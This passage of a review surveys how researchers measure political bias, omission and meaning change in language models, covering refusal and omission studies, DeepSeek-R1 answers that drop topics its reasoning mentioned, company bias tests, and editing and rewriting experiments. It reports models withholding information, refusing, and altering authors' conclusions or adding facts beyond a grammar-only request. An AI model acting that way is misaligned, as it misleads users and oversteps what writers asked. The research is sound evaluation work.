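A third standard is acceptance by readers of different views. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopts a version of it in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which says Claude should be able to describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support. This is known as passing the Ideological Turing Test. The standard suits disputes about values, but it makes an answer depend on each side's approval. People who reject the traffic studies may reject any accurate account of them, and an answer vague enough to offend nobody might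 pass.

Anthropic asks for factual accuracy as well as acceptance, and for several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Claude could then report what the traffic studies found and still present both views of fairness. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

Companies also have an interest in the results. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic publicised its work on neutrality while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI".

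### What most other models mention

A model can withhold a fact by refusing to answer or by answering without it. A reader who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* calls refusal hard censorship and omission soft censorship, though the researchers use "censorship" loosely and don't claim that every case was deliberate.

One study analysed 156,486 replies from 14 models to the request "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures. The models dated from 2024 and came from the United States, France, Israel, China and Russia. Each model answered in whichever of the United Nations' six official languages it supported. About 3.3 per cent of the replies were refusals, and another 8.8 per cent described the wrong person or were otherwise too unreliable to use.

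Some refusals were error messages, some were stock sentences that a model repeated for many names, and some were sentences that the model wrote for a single reply. A model judge identified the last kind by comparing each reply with a Wikipedia summary. At least one of its labels was questionable. Gemini replied that there were two famous people called Michael Collins, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut, and the judge labelled the reply a refusal.

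Refusals often concerned people from the model's home country. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and when asked about people born in Russia. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Gemini with its default safety filters refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. It also refused more than Gemini without the filters, but the paper lists a different version of the model for each setting, so the filters may not explain the whole difference.

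Counting refusals alone misses some omissions. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused questions about Chinese figures, but its answers often left out things that other models mentioned.

To measure omissions, the judge recorded whether each reply praised or accused the person in relation to a list of international crimes, human rights and UN development goals. If at least 80 per cent of the models with a usable reply mentioned the same praise or accusation, leaving it out counted as an omission.

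This rule can miss a gap that only a few models share. Suppose that all 14 models describe an invented minister who faces credible accusations of torture:

| Models that mention the accusation | Share | Omissions counted |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 93% | 1 |
| 12 | 86% | 2 |
| 11 | 79% | 0 |
| 2 | 14% | 0 |

When 11 models mention the accusation, there is no consensus, so the method counts no omissions. The three models that leave it out could be the panel's three Chinese ones, describing a Chinese minister. If one of those three had refused to answer, 11 of the remaining 13 replies (85 per cent) would mention the accusation, and the method would count omissions by the other two. In the last row, 12 models leave out the accusation, and the method counts no omission for any of them.

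This may be one reason the models agreed on at least one crime for only 9 of 57 figures born in China (16 per cent), compared with 102 of 408 born elsewhere in Asia (25 per cent). The results for China are very uncertain because, with nine figures, a single omission changes a model's rate by 11 points.

The researchers warn that a mostly Western panel may exaggerate omissions by non-Western models. The 80 per cent rule limits that problem somewhat. Nine of the 14 models are American, French or Israeli, so when all 14 reply, a consensus of 12 needs at least three of the five Chinese and Russian models. But the same rule means that a gap shared by three models can go undetected.

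Refusing can also improve a model's omission score, because the method scores only the questions that a model answers. Imagine 100 politicians, each with one widely reported accusation. Model A describes all 100 and leaves out the accusation in 20 cases, so its omission rate is 20 per cent. Model B refuses to discuss those 20 people and covers the accusation for everyone else, so its omission rate is zero. A combined measure would treat them alike:

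share withheld = r + (1 − r)s

Here r is the share of questions refused and s is the omission rate among the rest. Both models withhold the accusation in 20 per cent of cases.

### The model's own reasoning

Some models write out intermediate reasoning before their final answer. If the reasoning mentions something that the answer leaves out, the reasoning can serve as the reference for identifying the omission, and no panel is necessary.

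Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, applied this idea to DeepSeek-R1. They took 646 topics from an archive of articles that the Chinese authorities had suppressed and asked the model, in Chinese, to comment on each as a social issue in China. Their measure is

relevance score = 100 × topic words in the answer / topic words in the reasoning

If the topic is "village school closure" and the reasoning contains all three words but the answer contains only "school", the score is 33. A score of zero means the reasoning contains at least one topic word and the answer contains none.

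| Result | Topics | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 4 | 0.6% |
| Empty answer | 8 | 1.2% |
| Score of zero | 72 | 11.1% |
| Score above zero | 562 | 87.0% |

Counting only refusals would have identified problems with 1.9 per cent of the 646 topics. Including the zeros raises the total to 13 per cent. The zeros account for 11.1 per cent of all topics, although the paper describes this figure as a share of the non-empty answers. Zeros were more common for specific events than for general issues. The legal system, politics and history had the highest rates of blocked or off-topic answers, while technology and the environment had none.

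The measure is crude because an answer that says "classrooms" and "shut" instead of "school" and "closure" loses points even if it hides nothing. Reasoning also tends to restate the question, which an answer needn't do. To account for these problems, Qiu and colleagues tested 20 comparison topics, including global warming, the death of Queen Elizabeth II and internet censorship in Iran. None scored zero, and their scores were significantly higher overall.

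Twenty comparison topics are too few to rule out a similar rate of zeros among ordinary topics. If each also had an 11 per cent chance of scoring zero, a sample of 20 would contain no zeros about one time in ten. The comparison topics were also mostly world-famous and unrelated to China, and some of the suppressed stories may have scored zero only because they were obscure. Uncensored Chinese topics of similar prominence would have been a better control.

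In another check, the researchers gave R1's reasoning to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated its output as the answer R1 should have given. Words often missing from R1's actual answers included "objective", "dimension", "suggestion", "improve" and "transparency". The researchers take this as a sign that R1 avoids analysis and evaluation. But V3 received only a long piece of reasoning, with no instruction, so it may sometimes have written a review of that text, which would naturally contain most of those words.

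The paper also measures the similarity between the expected and real answers by weighting each word according to how many of the two texts contain it. With only two texts, the printed formula gives a weight of zero to any word that appears in just one of them:

log(2/(1 + 1)) = log 1 = 0

Such a score couldn't reflect omitted words. The software probably used a different version of the formula, but the published similarity figures are hard to interpret without knowing which one.

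Even a perfect comparison of reasoning and answers would have limits. Reasoning contains false starts, so a model that considers a rumour and rightly drops it would appear to be suppressing information. The comparison would also miss information absent from both the reasoning and the answer. About a quarter of the historical topics produced a blocked or off-topic answer, yet the expected and real answers on history were consistently similar. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning may also have strayed from the question in these cases.

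### A written standard

A company can also write down what counts as bias and have a judge apply the rules, as OpenAI did in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). The test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On border policy, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version says that the country "is being invaded" and asks why the military isn't making the border safer.

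A judge, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five faults and gives each answer an overall score from 0 to 1, where lower is better:

| Axis | Fault |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's view, beyond disagreement about facts |
| User escalation | Amplifying the slant of the question |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own |
| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasising one legitimate view or leaving out others, unless the user asked for one side |
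| Political refusal | Declining to discuss politics without a valid reason |

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. The models showed little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions but moderate bias on charged ones, and charged liberal questions had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones. The most common faults were personal opinions, asymmetric coverage and escalation.

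The score averages degrees of fault, so a 0.1 doesn't mean that one answer in ten is biased. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero. The scale is more useful for comparing models than for deciding how biased any one model is.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses, including recipes and computer code, show signs of political bias. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75 per cent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share were similar, OpenAI's ceiling would be about 0.17 per cent of political responses. That is still low, but it depends on the same judge.

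None of the five axes measures accuracy. An answer about the traffic charge could claim that only ten of the 20 studies found a fall in traffic, attribute the arguments to each side and give both sides the same space. It would misreport the evidence but could still score well on every axis, so a low bias score is not evidence that an answer is right. Other tests can measure accuracy, and measuring it separately from bias makes it easier to see what went wrong with an answer.

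The asymmetric coverage axis also depends on which viewpoints count as legitimate. Someone has to decide this for each topic, and people on different sides will often disagree with the decision. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) repeats the company's aim of keeping ChatGPT neutral but gives no newer scores.

### Mirrored requests

Anthropic's evaluation sends a model two requests on the same subject from opposing sides, such as one in favour of Democratic healthcare policies and one in favour of Republican ones. A judge checks whether the two responses are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, so the evaluation doesn't have to specify what a balanced answer contains. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

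The test has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, stories, jokes and analysis. The main score is the share of pairs that the judge considers even-handed. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins.

| Model | Published | System prompt | Even-handed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2025 | No | 97% |
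| Grok 4 | November 2025 | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | November 2025 | Yes | 66% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | September 2026 | No | 94.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | No | 98.3% |

In the 2025 comparison, Claude's system prompt told it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic says that such prompts can make an appreciable difference, so the comparison wasn't quite like for like. The September figures, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), were measured without such a prompt. They correspond to about 69 failures in 1,350 pairs for Mythos 5 and about 23 for Mythos 5.1. Most of the improvement was in humorous stories that argue for a position and in requests to persuade the user. Refusals also fell, from 5.1 to 2.1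 per cent.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). That machine-run site also tested Sonnet and Haiku on 36 of its own pairs of mirrored prompts, using a judge from another company, and between 34 and 36 pairs passed. The test was independent, but so small that even if all 36 pairs passed, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 90 per cent.

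Anthropic's main judge in 2025 was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models being tested. It agreed with GPT-5 about even-handedness on 92 per cent of individual pairs, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85 per cent of the time. But the six models' average score was 89.5 per cent, and two judges who passed that share of pairs at random would agree 81 per cent of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.57. Differences of two or three points between the leading models are thus weak evidence that one is more even-handed than another.

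The judges differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses when one was neutral and seemed helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama's 66 per cent depends partly on whether such a pair counts as equal treatment.

The percentage also leaves out the direction of the bias. If ten pairs in 100 fail, the score is 90 per cent whether all ten favour the left or five favour each side. Reporting the net shift as well would separate the two cases.

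Because each response serves as the reference for the other, the comparison misses faults that both share. Two essays can pass even if they are equally shallow or equally inaccurate. Where the evidence favours one side, a judge that checks for similarly strong evidence in both responses could even reward a model for making the weaker case look stronger than it is.

Treating two users equally also doesn't guarantee that either gets a balanced answer. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 per cent of its responses, the highest rate of the six models tested in 2025, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 35 per cent. Leaving out the other side is part of the task when a user asks for a persuasive essay, but it is more of a problem when the user asks what research supports a policy. The test includes both kinds of request.

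### Forcing a choice and comparing with parties

A model can help both sides equally and still favour one when told to pick a candidate. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report on a test by Convovo, a research and design studio. Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 American races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok named the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers, and GPT named the Democrat in 97 per cent.

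The choices varied a little with the district, but GPT still chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts (85 per cent), and Grok still chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones (65 per cent). There is no reference answer for which candidate is right, but leans this strong and consistent are clearly systematic.

Convovo's results are weaker evidence about ordinary use. The prompt didn't let the models compare the candidates and leave the choice to the voter, which both companies might prefer. OpenAI objected that Convovo had used the interface for developers, which doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Requests for voting advice also seem to be rare. In Anthropic's sample of American conversations with Claude, about 0.01 per cent asked whom or what to vote for. A hidden preference could still affect choices left to the model, such as which candidate's record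 to describe first, but Convovo's test doesn't show whether it does.

*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes a study of six models ahead of Sweden's 2026 election. The models wrote just over 148,000 texts on 107 issues, using 77 writing tasks that ranged from analyses to social media posts. The total fits three texts for each combination of model, issue and task (6 × 107 × 77 × 3 = 148,302). The researchers classified each text as for, against or neutral on the issue and compared it with what the parties said in the campaign.

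The models didn't favour any one party and were mostly near the middle. GPT's texts were mostly neutral. Grok differed markedly from the others on migration, crime and gender.

A model could be centrist on average even if every text it wrote was one-sided, because it might side with the left on half the issues and with the right on the other half. The political centre also differs between countries, so a text that is centrist in Sweden may look left-wing in the United States. Even within one country, models are poor at labelling texts as left, centre or right, as Kennedy and colleagues found with American news.

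### The sources behind an answer

The web pages a model finds can also make its answer one-sided. OpenAI left web search out of its evaluation because separate systems retrieve and select the sources. In Convovo's test, Grok's search results included a conservative Christian voter guide for 39 per cent of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, for 23 per cent. They also included nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia, so the search results alone may not explain Grok's choices.

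NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites, audited seven chatbots before the American midterm elections to see whether they cited partisan sites that imitate local newspapers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 81 of the 168 answers (48.2 per cent) cited at least one such site. Only one of those 81 answers identified a cited site as partisan.

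## Changes of meaning when a model edits a person's text

When someone asks a model to edit a draft, the draft is the reference, so researchers don't have to build one as they do for political questions. They can also give the draft back to its author and see what the author changes.

### One draft, two editors

The author's own revision serves as the human baseline, showing roughly how the draft would have changed without the model (the counterfactual). It is a stronger baseline than a human-written summary because the author knows best what the draft was supposed to say.

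Abdulhai and colleagues took their essays from a collection described in *ArgRewrite V.2* (Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues, 2022). Its 86 writers, most of them students, read the same article about self-driving cars and wrote a newspaper opinion piece for or against them. The instructions recommended a clear position, supporting evidence and a counter-argument. A few days later, each writer received an expert's comments on the draft and revised it at home. *Effective Interfaces for Student-Driven Revision Sessions for Argumentative Writing* (Afrin, Kashefi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the comments covered the quality of the argument and the overall structure. The average length rose from 516 to 568 words.

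Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the expert's comments. They used five instructions:

| Name in the paper | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|
| General | "Revise the essay" |
| Minimal | "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count" |
| Grammar | "Revise this essay for grammar" |
| Completion | Treat the draft as a first paragraph and finish the essay |
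| Expansion | Expand on the draft's ideas in more detail and depth |

Only the general revision with comments matches the task that the writers had. Completion and expansion ask for new text, so large changes are expected. The name "minimal" is misleading, because a model that replaced every sentence with another of the same length would have followed the prompt, though the paper describes these edits as making only necessary corrections.

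### Measuring how far an edit moves a text

If e(x) is the embedding of text x, each edit produces an arrow

v_i = e(edit_i) − e(draft_i)

The arrow's length shows how far essay i moved. To put a number on whether the arrows share a direction, one could calculate

consistency = |average of v_i| / average of |v_i|

which is 1 if every essay moves the same way and close to 0 if the movements cancel. Abdulhai and colleagues instead show the directions in plots, using principal component analysis to reduce each embedding to the two dimensions along which the texts vary most. The models' arrows, much longer than the authors' and nearly parallel, end in a region that contains none of the human essays. GPT-5 mini moved the essays furthest and Claude Haiku the least, and a second embedding model gave similar results.

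The researchers also compared the words themselves, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let P(w) and Q(w) be the shares of the draft and the edit made up by word w, and let M(w) be the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ P(w) log₂(P(w)/M(w)) + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂(Q(w)/M(w))

The result is 0 if both texts use the same words in the same proportions and 1 if they have no words in common. It shows how much vocabulary changed but can't show whether the change mattered. Take the invented sentence "Self-driving cars are not safe":

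| Edit | JSD | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles are not safe | 0.40 | Nearly the same |
| Self-driving cars are safe | 0.11 | Reversed |

Finally, they counted parts of speech, such as nouns and pronouns, and words that a standard dictionary links to emotions.

### Minimal and grammar-only edits

The authors' own revisions mostly had a divergence of 0.2 to 0.3 from their first drafts. Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.476, and GPT-5 mini's were nearly three times the human level. For the two lighter instructions, the averages were:

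| Instruction | Claude Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Minimal", with comments | 0.570 | 0.576 | 0.616 |
| Grammar, with comments | 0.320 | 0.375 | 0.479 |
| Grammar, without comments | 0.189 | 0.252 | 0.284 |

Claude Haiku changed more vocabulary under the "minimal" instruction than in its general revisions, probably because the prompt included an instruction to rewrite. These results are therefore poor evidence that models ignore requests for light edits.

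According to the abstract, models changed the meaning of essays even when they had expert feedback and were asked only for grammar edits. But the experts had commented on the writers' arguments as well as their language, so these models had conflicting instructions. Without the comments, the grammar edits changed about as much vocabulary as the writers' own full revisions did, but they moved the essays much less in embedding space than "minimal" rewrites without comments did (0.039 versus 0.347 for Gemini, and 0.051 versus 0.240 for GPT-5 mini). Still, correcting grammar should change fewer words than revising a whole essay, so even the grammar edits made without comments seem heavier than necessary.

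The models also made the essays less personal. In general revisions, they used 57 to 90 per cent more adjectives than the drafts and 40 to 60 per cent fewer pronouns. Under the "minimal" instruction, adjectives rose by 40 to 87 per cent and pronouns fell by 31 to 56 per cent. When revising, the essay writers typically changed their use of each part of speech by less than 5 per cent.

Positive words became 37 to 54 per cent more common and negative words 24 to 38 per cent more common. The paper's introduction overstates this as "roughly doubling". Some of the increase may come from changes in grammar, because a text with fewer pronouns and articles has a larger share of every other kind of word. A dictionary count also ignores context, so "safe" counts as positive in "not safe".

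### A change of style or a change of meaning?

Abdulhai and colleagues treat movement in embedding space as a change in meaning, but embeddings also reflect style. Replacing "I think" with formal, impersonal prose could move an essay's embedding a long way without changing its argument.

An essay's meaning can also change when its arrow is short. The writers' own revisions produced short arrows, yet they often changed what the essays said substantially. In Kashefi and colleagues' study, trained annotators classified the changes that the writers made between their first and second drafts. Of 1,627 sentence-level changes, 997 (61 per cent) altered the content, such as a claim, a reason or a piece of evidence. The other 630 were surface changes to wording, grammar or organisation. The annotators agreed well on this distinction (κ = 0.71).

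Authors are entitled to change their own arguments, so a model that changes less content than the author does isn't necessarily the better editor. Whether the author would accept the new conclusion as their own matters more, and reading the edits gives the clearest evidence of that.

One writer argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to revise the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready, so the reason now contradicts the conclusion. The edit also dropped "perhaps", a loss of hedging like those Belem and colleagues measured.

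In another essay, the first draft weighed both sides of self-driving cars and ended with the author wary of them and unwilling to buy one. In the second draft, the author opposed making them popular, arguing that they would encourage inattention, eliminate jobs and cope badly with the weather. GPT-5 mini's general revision kept the refusal to buy one, but supported "careful integration" of the technology and gradual adoption. Either revision could pass as a clearer statement of the first draft, and only the author's own revision shows which way the author was leaning.

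GPT-5 mini also added facts to the story that opened the essay. The writer had described how a roommate's friends swerved into a tree on a slippery road. The model attributed the crash to impaired judgement and a lapse of attention as well as the road, although the writer hadn't said what the driver did wrong.

Abdulhai and colleagues write that models frequently changed the essays' conclusions and moved them towards support for self-driving cars, but they give examples instead of a rate. One could measure the rate by labelling each first draft, writer's revision and model's edit as for, against or neutral. The rate at which writers changed position in their own revisions would be the human baseline.

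### An experiment with 100 writers

Abdulhai and colleagues also randomly assigned 100 native English speakers in the United States to answer the question "Does money lead to happiness?" either alone (45 people) or with access to GPT-4o mini (55 people). Before analysing the results, they used the transcripts, the essays and the writers' own estimates to divide the second group into 27 people who used the model heavily and 28 who made little or no use of it to generate text.

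Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without a model did, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays. Light users gave ratings similar to those of people who wrote without a model.

GPT-4o classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. If 30 per cent of the people writing alone had been neutral, for example, the figure for heavy users would be 51 per cent, a gap of 21 percentage points. The paper's introduction describes the result as "a 70% change in the argumentative stance of essays", which readers could easily take to mean that seven in ten essays changed sides.

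The study randomly assigned access to the model, but writers chose how much to use it. People without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them and might have written neutral essays anyway. Classifying users before the analysis prevents the researchers from choosing a dividing line to suit the results, but it doesn't make the groups comparable.

Randomisation supports the comparison between all 55 people with access and all 45 without. Suppose again that 30 per cent of the people writing alone were neutral, and that light users were no different. About 40 per cent of all the people with access would then be neutral. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap of at least ten points more than a quarter of the time.

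The study also lacks direct evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the essays misrepresented their writers' opinions, because the questions participants answered beforehand covered their writing habits and attitudes to AI, not their views on money. Some users may never have told the model what they thought. In one transcript, the user had the model set out several perspectives and then told it, "Now reach a conclusion." The model replied that money was crucial but not the only factor. The user hadn't specified whether the conclusion should be neutral or take a side.

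The labels are uncertain too. One person who wrote alone argued that money leads to happiness when it meets basic needs such as food and safety. A judge could label that essay either "for" or "neutral".

### Peer reviews at a machine-learning conference

The third part of the study covers professional writing. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) uses peer reviews to decide which papers to accept, and its 2026 round received about 75,000 reviews. A commercial detector, Pangram, classified 21 per cent of them as machine-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues selected about 9,000 papers that had one review classified as entirely human-written and one as entirely machine-written. A model judge then extracted up to three strengths and three weaknesses from each review.

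The machine-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 4.13 for the human ones. The difference is 0.30 points, or 7 per cent, but the abstract gives it as "a full point" and the results section as 10 per cent.

The paper reports differences in criteria mainly as relative changes, which look dramatic when a criterion is rare. Its appendix gives each criterion as a share of all the available slots, three per review. Multiplying by three gives the approximate share of reviews that mention it:

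| Criterion | Human reviews | Machine-written reviews | Difference | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | 17.3% | 11.7% | −5.6 points | −32% |
| Clarity, as a weakness | 13.9% | 5.8% | −8.1 points | −58% |
| Generalisation, as a weakness | 10.7% | 18.2% | +7.5 points | +70% |
| Scalability, as a weakness | 3.2% | 6.8% | +3.6 points | +111% |
| Reproducibility, as a strength | 1.9% | 4.4% | +2.5 points | +135% |

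Reproducibility has the largest relative change in the table but the smallest change in percentage points.

Comparing two reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers, but not between reviewers. Someone who breaks the conference's rules by having a model write the review may also have less time or expertise, and might have judged the paper differently from the other reviewer even without the model. This part of the study has no earlier draft or second version by the same reviewer, so it lacks the counterfactual that makes the essay comparison useful.

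The result also depends on the detector. If its mistakes were random, they would mix the two groups and make the differences look smaller than they are. But if the detector were more likely to flag bland reviews, and bland reviews rarely discussed clarity, it could create some of the difference. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may make errors and introduce correlations.

### The same complaint in 36 voices

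A more direct way to separate style from meaning is to tell a model to change a text's style but not its facts, then check the facts. Priest (2026) did this in *Same Facts, Different Remedy* with American consumers' complaints about financial companies. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini rewrote each complaint in 36 voices, one for each combination of two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. The prompt told them to preserve every fact, amount, date and allegation and to change only the style.

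The main test used 1,000 complaints. Among versions of the same complaint, the voices accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in vocabulary scores, but at most 2.3 per cent of the variation in any content score, such as the severity of the harm or the evidence cited. Priest's results therefore show that a text's style can change a great deal with little change in its overall content, which is a reason for caution in interpreting embedding movements. But broad scores like these can miss a change to a single fact.

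To look for such changes, Priest had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2 audit all 36 versions that GPT-4o mini wrote of each of 40 complaints, a total of 1,440 rewrites. Each auditor compared the rewrite with the original and listed every difference in amounts, dates, the order of events, responsibility, certainty, the remedy requested and other facts. For example, saying that the bank made an error when the customer had only suspected one would count as a change in certainty. The auditor then marked a difference as material if it could reasonably lead a careful complaints handler to a different decision. A separate program checked dollar amounts and years exactly.

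The auditors also checked 150 complaints that GPT-4o mini had rewritten in a single standard style:

| Rewrites with a material change, according to | 36 voices | One standard style |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.7% | |
| Either auditor | 13.2% | 6.5% |
| Both auditors | 1.8% | 0.2% |

The prompt for the standard style also told the model to preserve the strength and certainty of each claim, which may have helped. But the two prompts also asked for different styles, and the figures of 13.2 and 6.5 per cent are uncertain enough that chance could explain the gap.

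The auditors agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (κ = 0.16). GPT-5.2 confirmed about half of the changes that Claude flagged, and Claude confirmed about 15 per cent of those that GPT-5.2 flagged. The true rate may lie outside the range of 1.8 to 13.2 per cent, since both auditors could miss the same change or wrongly flag the same edit.

Priest tested the auditors on 100 complaints with deliberately altered facts, and they caught 99 and 98 per cent. The alterations were blatant, such as an added bank error with a documented loss, so the test provides little evidence about subtler ones. It also couldn't measure how often the auditors raised false alarms, because it contained no rewrites known to have preserved every fact. Amounts were among the most commonly flagged categories, yet the exact check found different dollar amounts in only 0.3 per cent of rewrites and different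 years in 1.0 per cent. Some of the flags may therefore concern how a rewrite described an amount, or may be mistakes, and human annotators would help to determine which.

All of these rates are for a single rewrite, and repeated edits could add more changes.

Priest also had models decide whether each complainant should receive nothing, a correction or money. GPT-4o mini's decision about money differed between two versions of the same complaint in 3.8 per cent of pairs. Among the 40 audited complaints the rate was 5.0 per cent, and excluding every rewrite with a flagged material change or a different dollar amount lowered it only to 4.7 per cent. Unless the auditors missed many changes, most of these differences came from the wording rather than from altered facts.

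## Errors that build up over repeated rewriting

Drift is the change that accumulates when a document passes through language models several times. For example, someone might use a model to shorten a report, make its tone friendlier and translate it, then send it to a colleague who pastes it into another model. Leaving 98 per cent of texts intact in each rewrite may therefore not be good enough.

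Researchers study drift with a transmission chain, in which each output becomes the next input. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the design in 1932 to study human memory. One person reads a story and retells it, the next person works only from that retelling, and so on, as in the children's game of telephone. With language models, the chain is

text_(i+1) = model(instruction, text_i)

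Each step is a new conversation, so the model receives only the latest version. The researcher keeps the original and can compare every later version with it.

### Three courses of drift

Drift can level off, grow steadily or move towards a kind of text that the model favours. Suppose that three invented models repeatedly paraphrase a text, and that the researcher counts its words:

| What the model does on each pass | Start | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 10 |
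|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts 20 words on the first pass, then nothing | 200 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Cuts 10 words every time | 200 | 190 | 180 | 170 | 100 |
| Moves halfway towards 100 words | 200 | 150 | 125 | 113 | 100 |
| Moves halfway towards 100 words, shorter original | 40 | 70 | 85 | 93 | 100 |

After ten passes, steady cutting and the pull towards 100 words have both halved the longer text. Researchers can tell them apart using the shorter original, because steady cutting would have reduced it to nothing after four passes. To find a favoured end point, researchers therefore need to start from very different texts and examine more than the average. If half the originals had 160 words and half had 40, the pull towards 100 would leave the average length unchanged while making all the texts alike in length.

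### Favoured end points

Researchers who study how culture spreads call a favoured end point an attractor. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked for attractors in chains of 50 passes. They started from 20 human-written texts, ran each chain five times and tested six models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-4o-mini. They told the model to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it or to continue it, depending on the chain. Automatic tools scored every version for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

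For each property, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial one:

final = I + s × initial

If another 50 passes had the same effect, and then another 50, the scores would approach a fixed value as long as s was between −1 and 1. That value is the attractor's position, and the attractor's strength is how little the starting point matters:

position = I/(1 − s)

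strength = 1 − s

Suppose that texts with positivity scores of −0.8, 0 and 0.8 end up at −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Then I is 0.2 and s is 0.5, so the attractor has a position of 0.4 and a strength of 0.5.

Looser instructions produced stronger attractors, which were strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Of the four properties, toxicity had the strongest attractor, with scores falling quickly to nearly zero. When rephrasing, the models largely preserved the spread of positivity scores. GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral tended to lengthen them.

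Only the rephrasing results are evidence of distortion, because the other two instructions ask for new text. Removing rudeness in a paraphrase is an unrequested change of tone, similar to the loss of anger in news summaries.

Results after one pass can also fail to predict results after many. When models wrote a new text inspired by the one they were given, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama-3-8B's after the first pass, but after nine passes Llama's was much less toxic.

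The formula yields an attractor very easily. Perez and colleagues found one for every combination of model, instruction and property. But a strong attractor by this measure doesn't mean that the texts end up alike. If the final scores had nothing to do with the initial ones, s would be 0 and the strength would be 1, even if the final scores were scattered over the whole scale. In the two Llama models' chains, positivity split into two clusters. A straight line gives only one attractor position, which could fall between the clusters, where there are few texts.

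### Translation there and back

Tone and length don't show whether a text's facts survive rewriting. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested whether facts survive by having models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. They used 150 news articles, 150 book summaries and 150 film-script texts, each 100 to 200 words long. The main models were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which are both small and now old.

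One article reported that a lorry driver had been fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. Llama repeatedly translated the article into Thai and back. By the tenth pass, a bus had received a $50,000 fine. By the hundredth, the story included an explosion, and a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a large rock.

The researchers measured these errors with FActScore, using the original article as the knowledge source. Used this way, the score measures faithfulness to the article, not truthfulness, and it still doesn't detect omissions.

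The paper reports the average change in the score per pass. For the news articles, it was:

| | French | German | Dutch | Vietnamese | Chinese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.004 | −0.005 | −0.005 | −0.008 | −0.011 | −0.018 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.007 | −0.011 | −0.011 | −0.027 | −0.024 | −0.038 |

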